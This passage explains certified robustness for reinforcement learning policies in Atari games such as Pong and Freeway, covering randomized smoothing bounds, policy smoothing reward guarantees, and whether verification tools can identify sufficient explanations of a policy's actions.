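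Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\tilde Q_1$ and $\tilde Q_2$ are the two highest averages, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve.

Q-values for Pong from Mnih and colleagues illustrate the size of the radius when the only actions are "up" and "down" and Q-values lie between −1 and 1. When the ball is close, average Q-values of 0.7 and −0.9 give a radius of $1.34\sigma$. When it is far away, averages of 0.70 and 0.68 give only $0.021\sigma$. Wu and colleagues found that the radius rose and fell periodically in Pong, and they suggest that policies are more confident when the ball is moving towards the paddle.

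More noise increases the radius at first, but it also makes the averages more alike and eventually ruins the policy's play. For Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, the radius with the ball close would be 0.040. A change of one grey level to every value in a four-frame stack has a length of 0.66, about 16 times that radius. In this example, smoothing would therefore not certify the policy against all changes of one grey level, whereas the relaxation did so for Zhang and colleagues' specially trained Pong policy. In Freeway, the policy tolerates much more noise, up to a $\sigma$ of at least 1.0, and Wu and colleagues could certify it against far larger perturbations.

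Smoothing can also give reward guarantees without protecting every action. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use it this way because some wrong moves in Pong cost little. Their policy adds fresh noise to each new observation. If it reaches a given score with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

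$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $B$ limits the overall length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together. A policy that wins 95% of the time will win at least 74% of the time if $B$ equals $\sigma$, but the guarantee falls to 36% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$.

The difficult part of the proof is handling an attacker who sees how the noise affected earlier moves and chooses later perturbations accordingly. Proofs for image classifiers do not allow for this. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, adapting gives the attacker no advantage, and the attacker may as well use the whole budget on one input in the first observation. This shifts a single normal distribution by $B$, which leads to the formula. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about the game or the policy.

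They tested the method on two simple control tasks, a shortened version of Freeway, and one-round Pong, which ends at the first point, after about 100 steps. In Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed policies' guaranteed performance was higher than the undefended policies' actual performance under attack. The smoothed policies also did much better under attack than the guarantee required, although this may be because the attack was weak.

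These guarantees do not cover the invisible changes discussed here. Changing every pixel by one grey level is a change of length 0.33 in one frame and 3.3 over 100 frames. To guarantee that a policy with a 95% win rate still wins half of its rounds under such changes, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2, which is twice the full range from black to white and enough noise to hide the ball.

Longer games make this worse. If an attacker can perturb every frame by a length of $\varepsilon$, the total perturbation over $H$ frames can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt H$, and Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. The strength of the guarantee also depends partly on which statistic it covers. Wu and colleagues give separate bounds for the average score and for percentiles. In a full game, scores range from −21 to 21. If $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ equals $\sigma$,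 the bound on the average drops by 33.5 points, so even a perfect policy has a guaranteed average of only −12.5. The median score under the same attack, however, is at least as high as the 16th percentile without an attack. If the policy wins 21–0 in nine out of ten noisy games without an attack, its guaranteed median under attack is still 21.

A third bound in *CROP* comes from a search closer to the one Zhang and colleagues considered impractical. The search uses the action guarantees to list the actions a perturbation could cause in each state, follows every resulting game, and records the worst score. This works only if the game is deterministic, and in Pong it produced useful results only for small perturbations. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses optimisation to look directly for the lowest possible average reward.

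All the smoothing guarantees depend on samples of noise, so they hold only with a stated confidence, often 95%. They also apply only to the smoothed policy, so an engineer who runs the policy without the noise has no guarantee about what it will do.

### What a proof shows about a policy's reasons

A certificate can rule out, as reasons for an action, some of the non-robust features that worry Korkmaz. If an action is certified for changes of one grey level, it stays the same whichever of these features a change of that size reverses. An explanation of the action can therefore ignore those features without leaving out anything decisive.

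Zhang and colleagues' certified Pong policy is therefore a counterexample to any general form of the explanation step. It won 21–0, and none of its actions in the tested games depended on features that a change of one grey level can reverse, so Pong does not require such features. Removing them may lower scores in other games, since the certified Freeway policy scored 30.0 and the policy with standard training scored 34.0.

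The counterexample is narrow, though. The certificate does not cover a pattern of three or four grey levels, which may be just as invisible. The result also does not hold for standard policies. The standard Pong policy had no certified actions and lost every point under attack.

A certificate also doesn't show which features the policy responds to. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, one policy chooses between two actions at random in every state. It ignores its observations, so perturbing them has no effect, and it earns a discounted total reward of 50 with or without an attacker. The best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attacker and 0 with one. The random policy is perfectly robust, but no feature of the state could explain its choices.

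Verification tools can reveal more about a policy's reasons if they test an explanation directly. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same action, however the other inputs vary within a stated range. To find such a set, a program can start with every input fixed and release them one at a time. It leaves an input free if it can prove that the action still cannot change, and otherwise fixes it again.

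Suppose both inputs in the two-input example range from 0 to 1. With $x_1$ fixed at 0.5, the lead is at least 0.5 for any $x_2$, so "$x_1$ is 0.5" is a sufficient explanation. Interval bounds give a minimum lead of only $1-0.5-0.5=0$, so a program that relied on them would keep both inputs in the explanation. Loose bounds thus make explanations longer than necessary but not false. The number of proofs is another obstacle, since releasing pixels one at a time would take 28,224 proofs for one Atari decision.

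Even a proven explanation can leave out a pattern too faint to see. The braking rule from earlier brakes when $0.6v+0.8n>0.5$, where $v$ is the pedestrian and $n$ is the faint pattern. In a scene with $v=1$ and $n=1$, the pedestrian is provably sufficient for braking, because the score is at least 0.6 however the pattern varies between 0 and 1. The pattern is also sufficient, because it keeps the score at 0.8 or more even on an empty road. A program that drops features from the explanation one by one, as long as the rest are sufficient, will drop whichever of the two it tries first and report only the other.

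The result also depends on the range. If $n$ can fall to −1, the pedestrian is no longer sufficient, and the program has to include the pattern. To find out whether a policy's decisions have invisible reasons as well as visible ones, researchers would have to look for all the smallest sufficient sets over a range wide enough to reverse the patterns they suspect.
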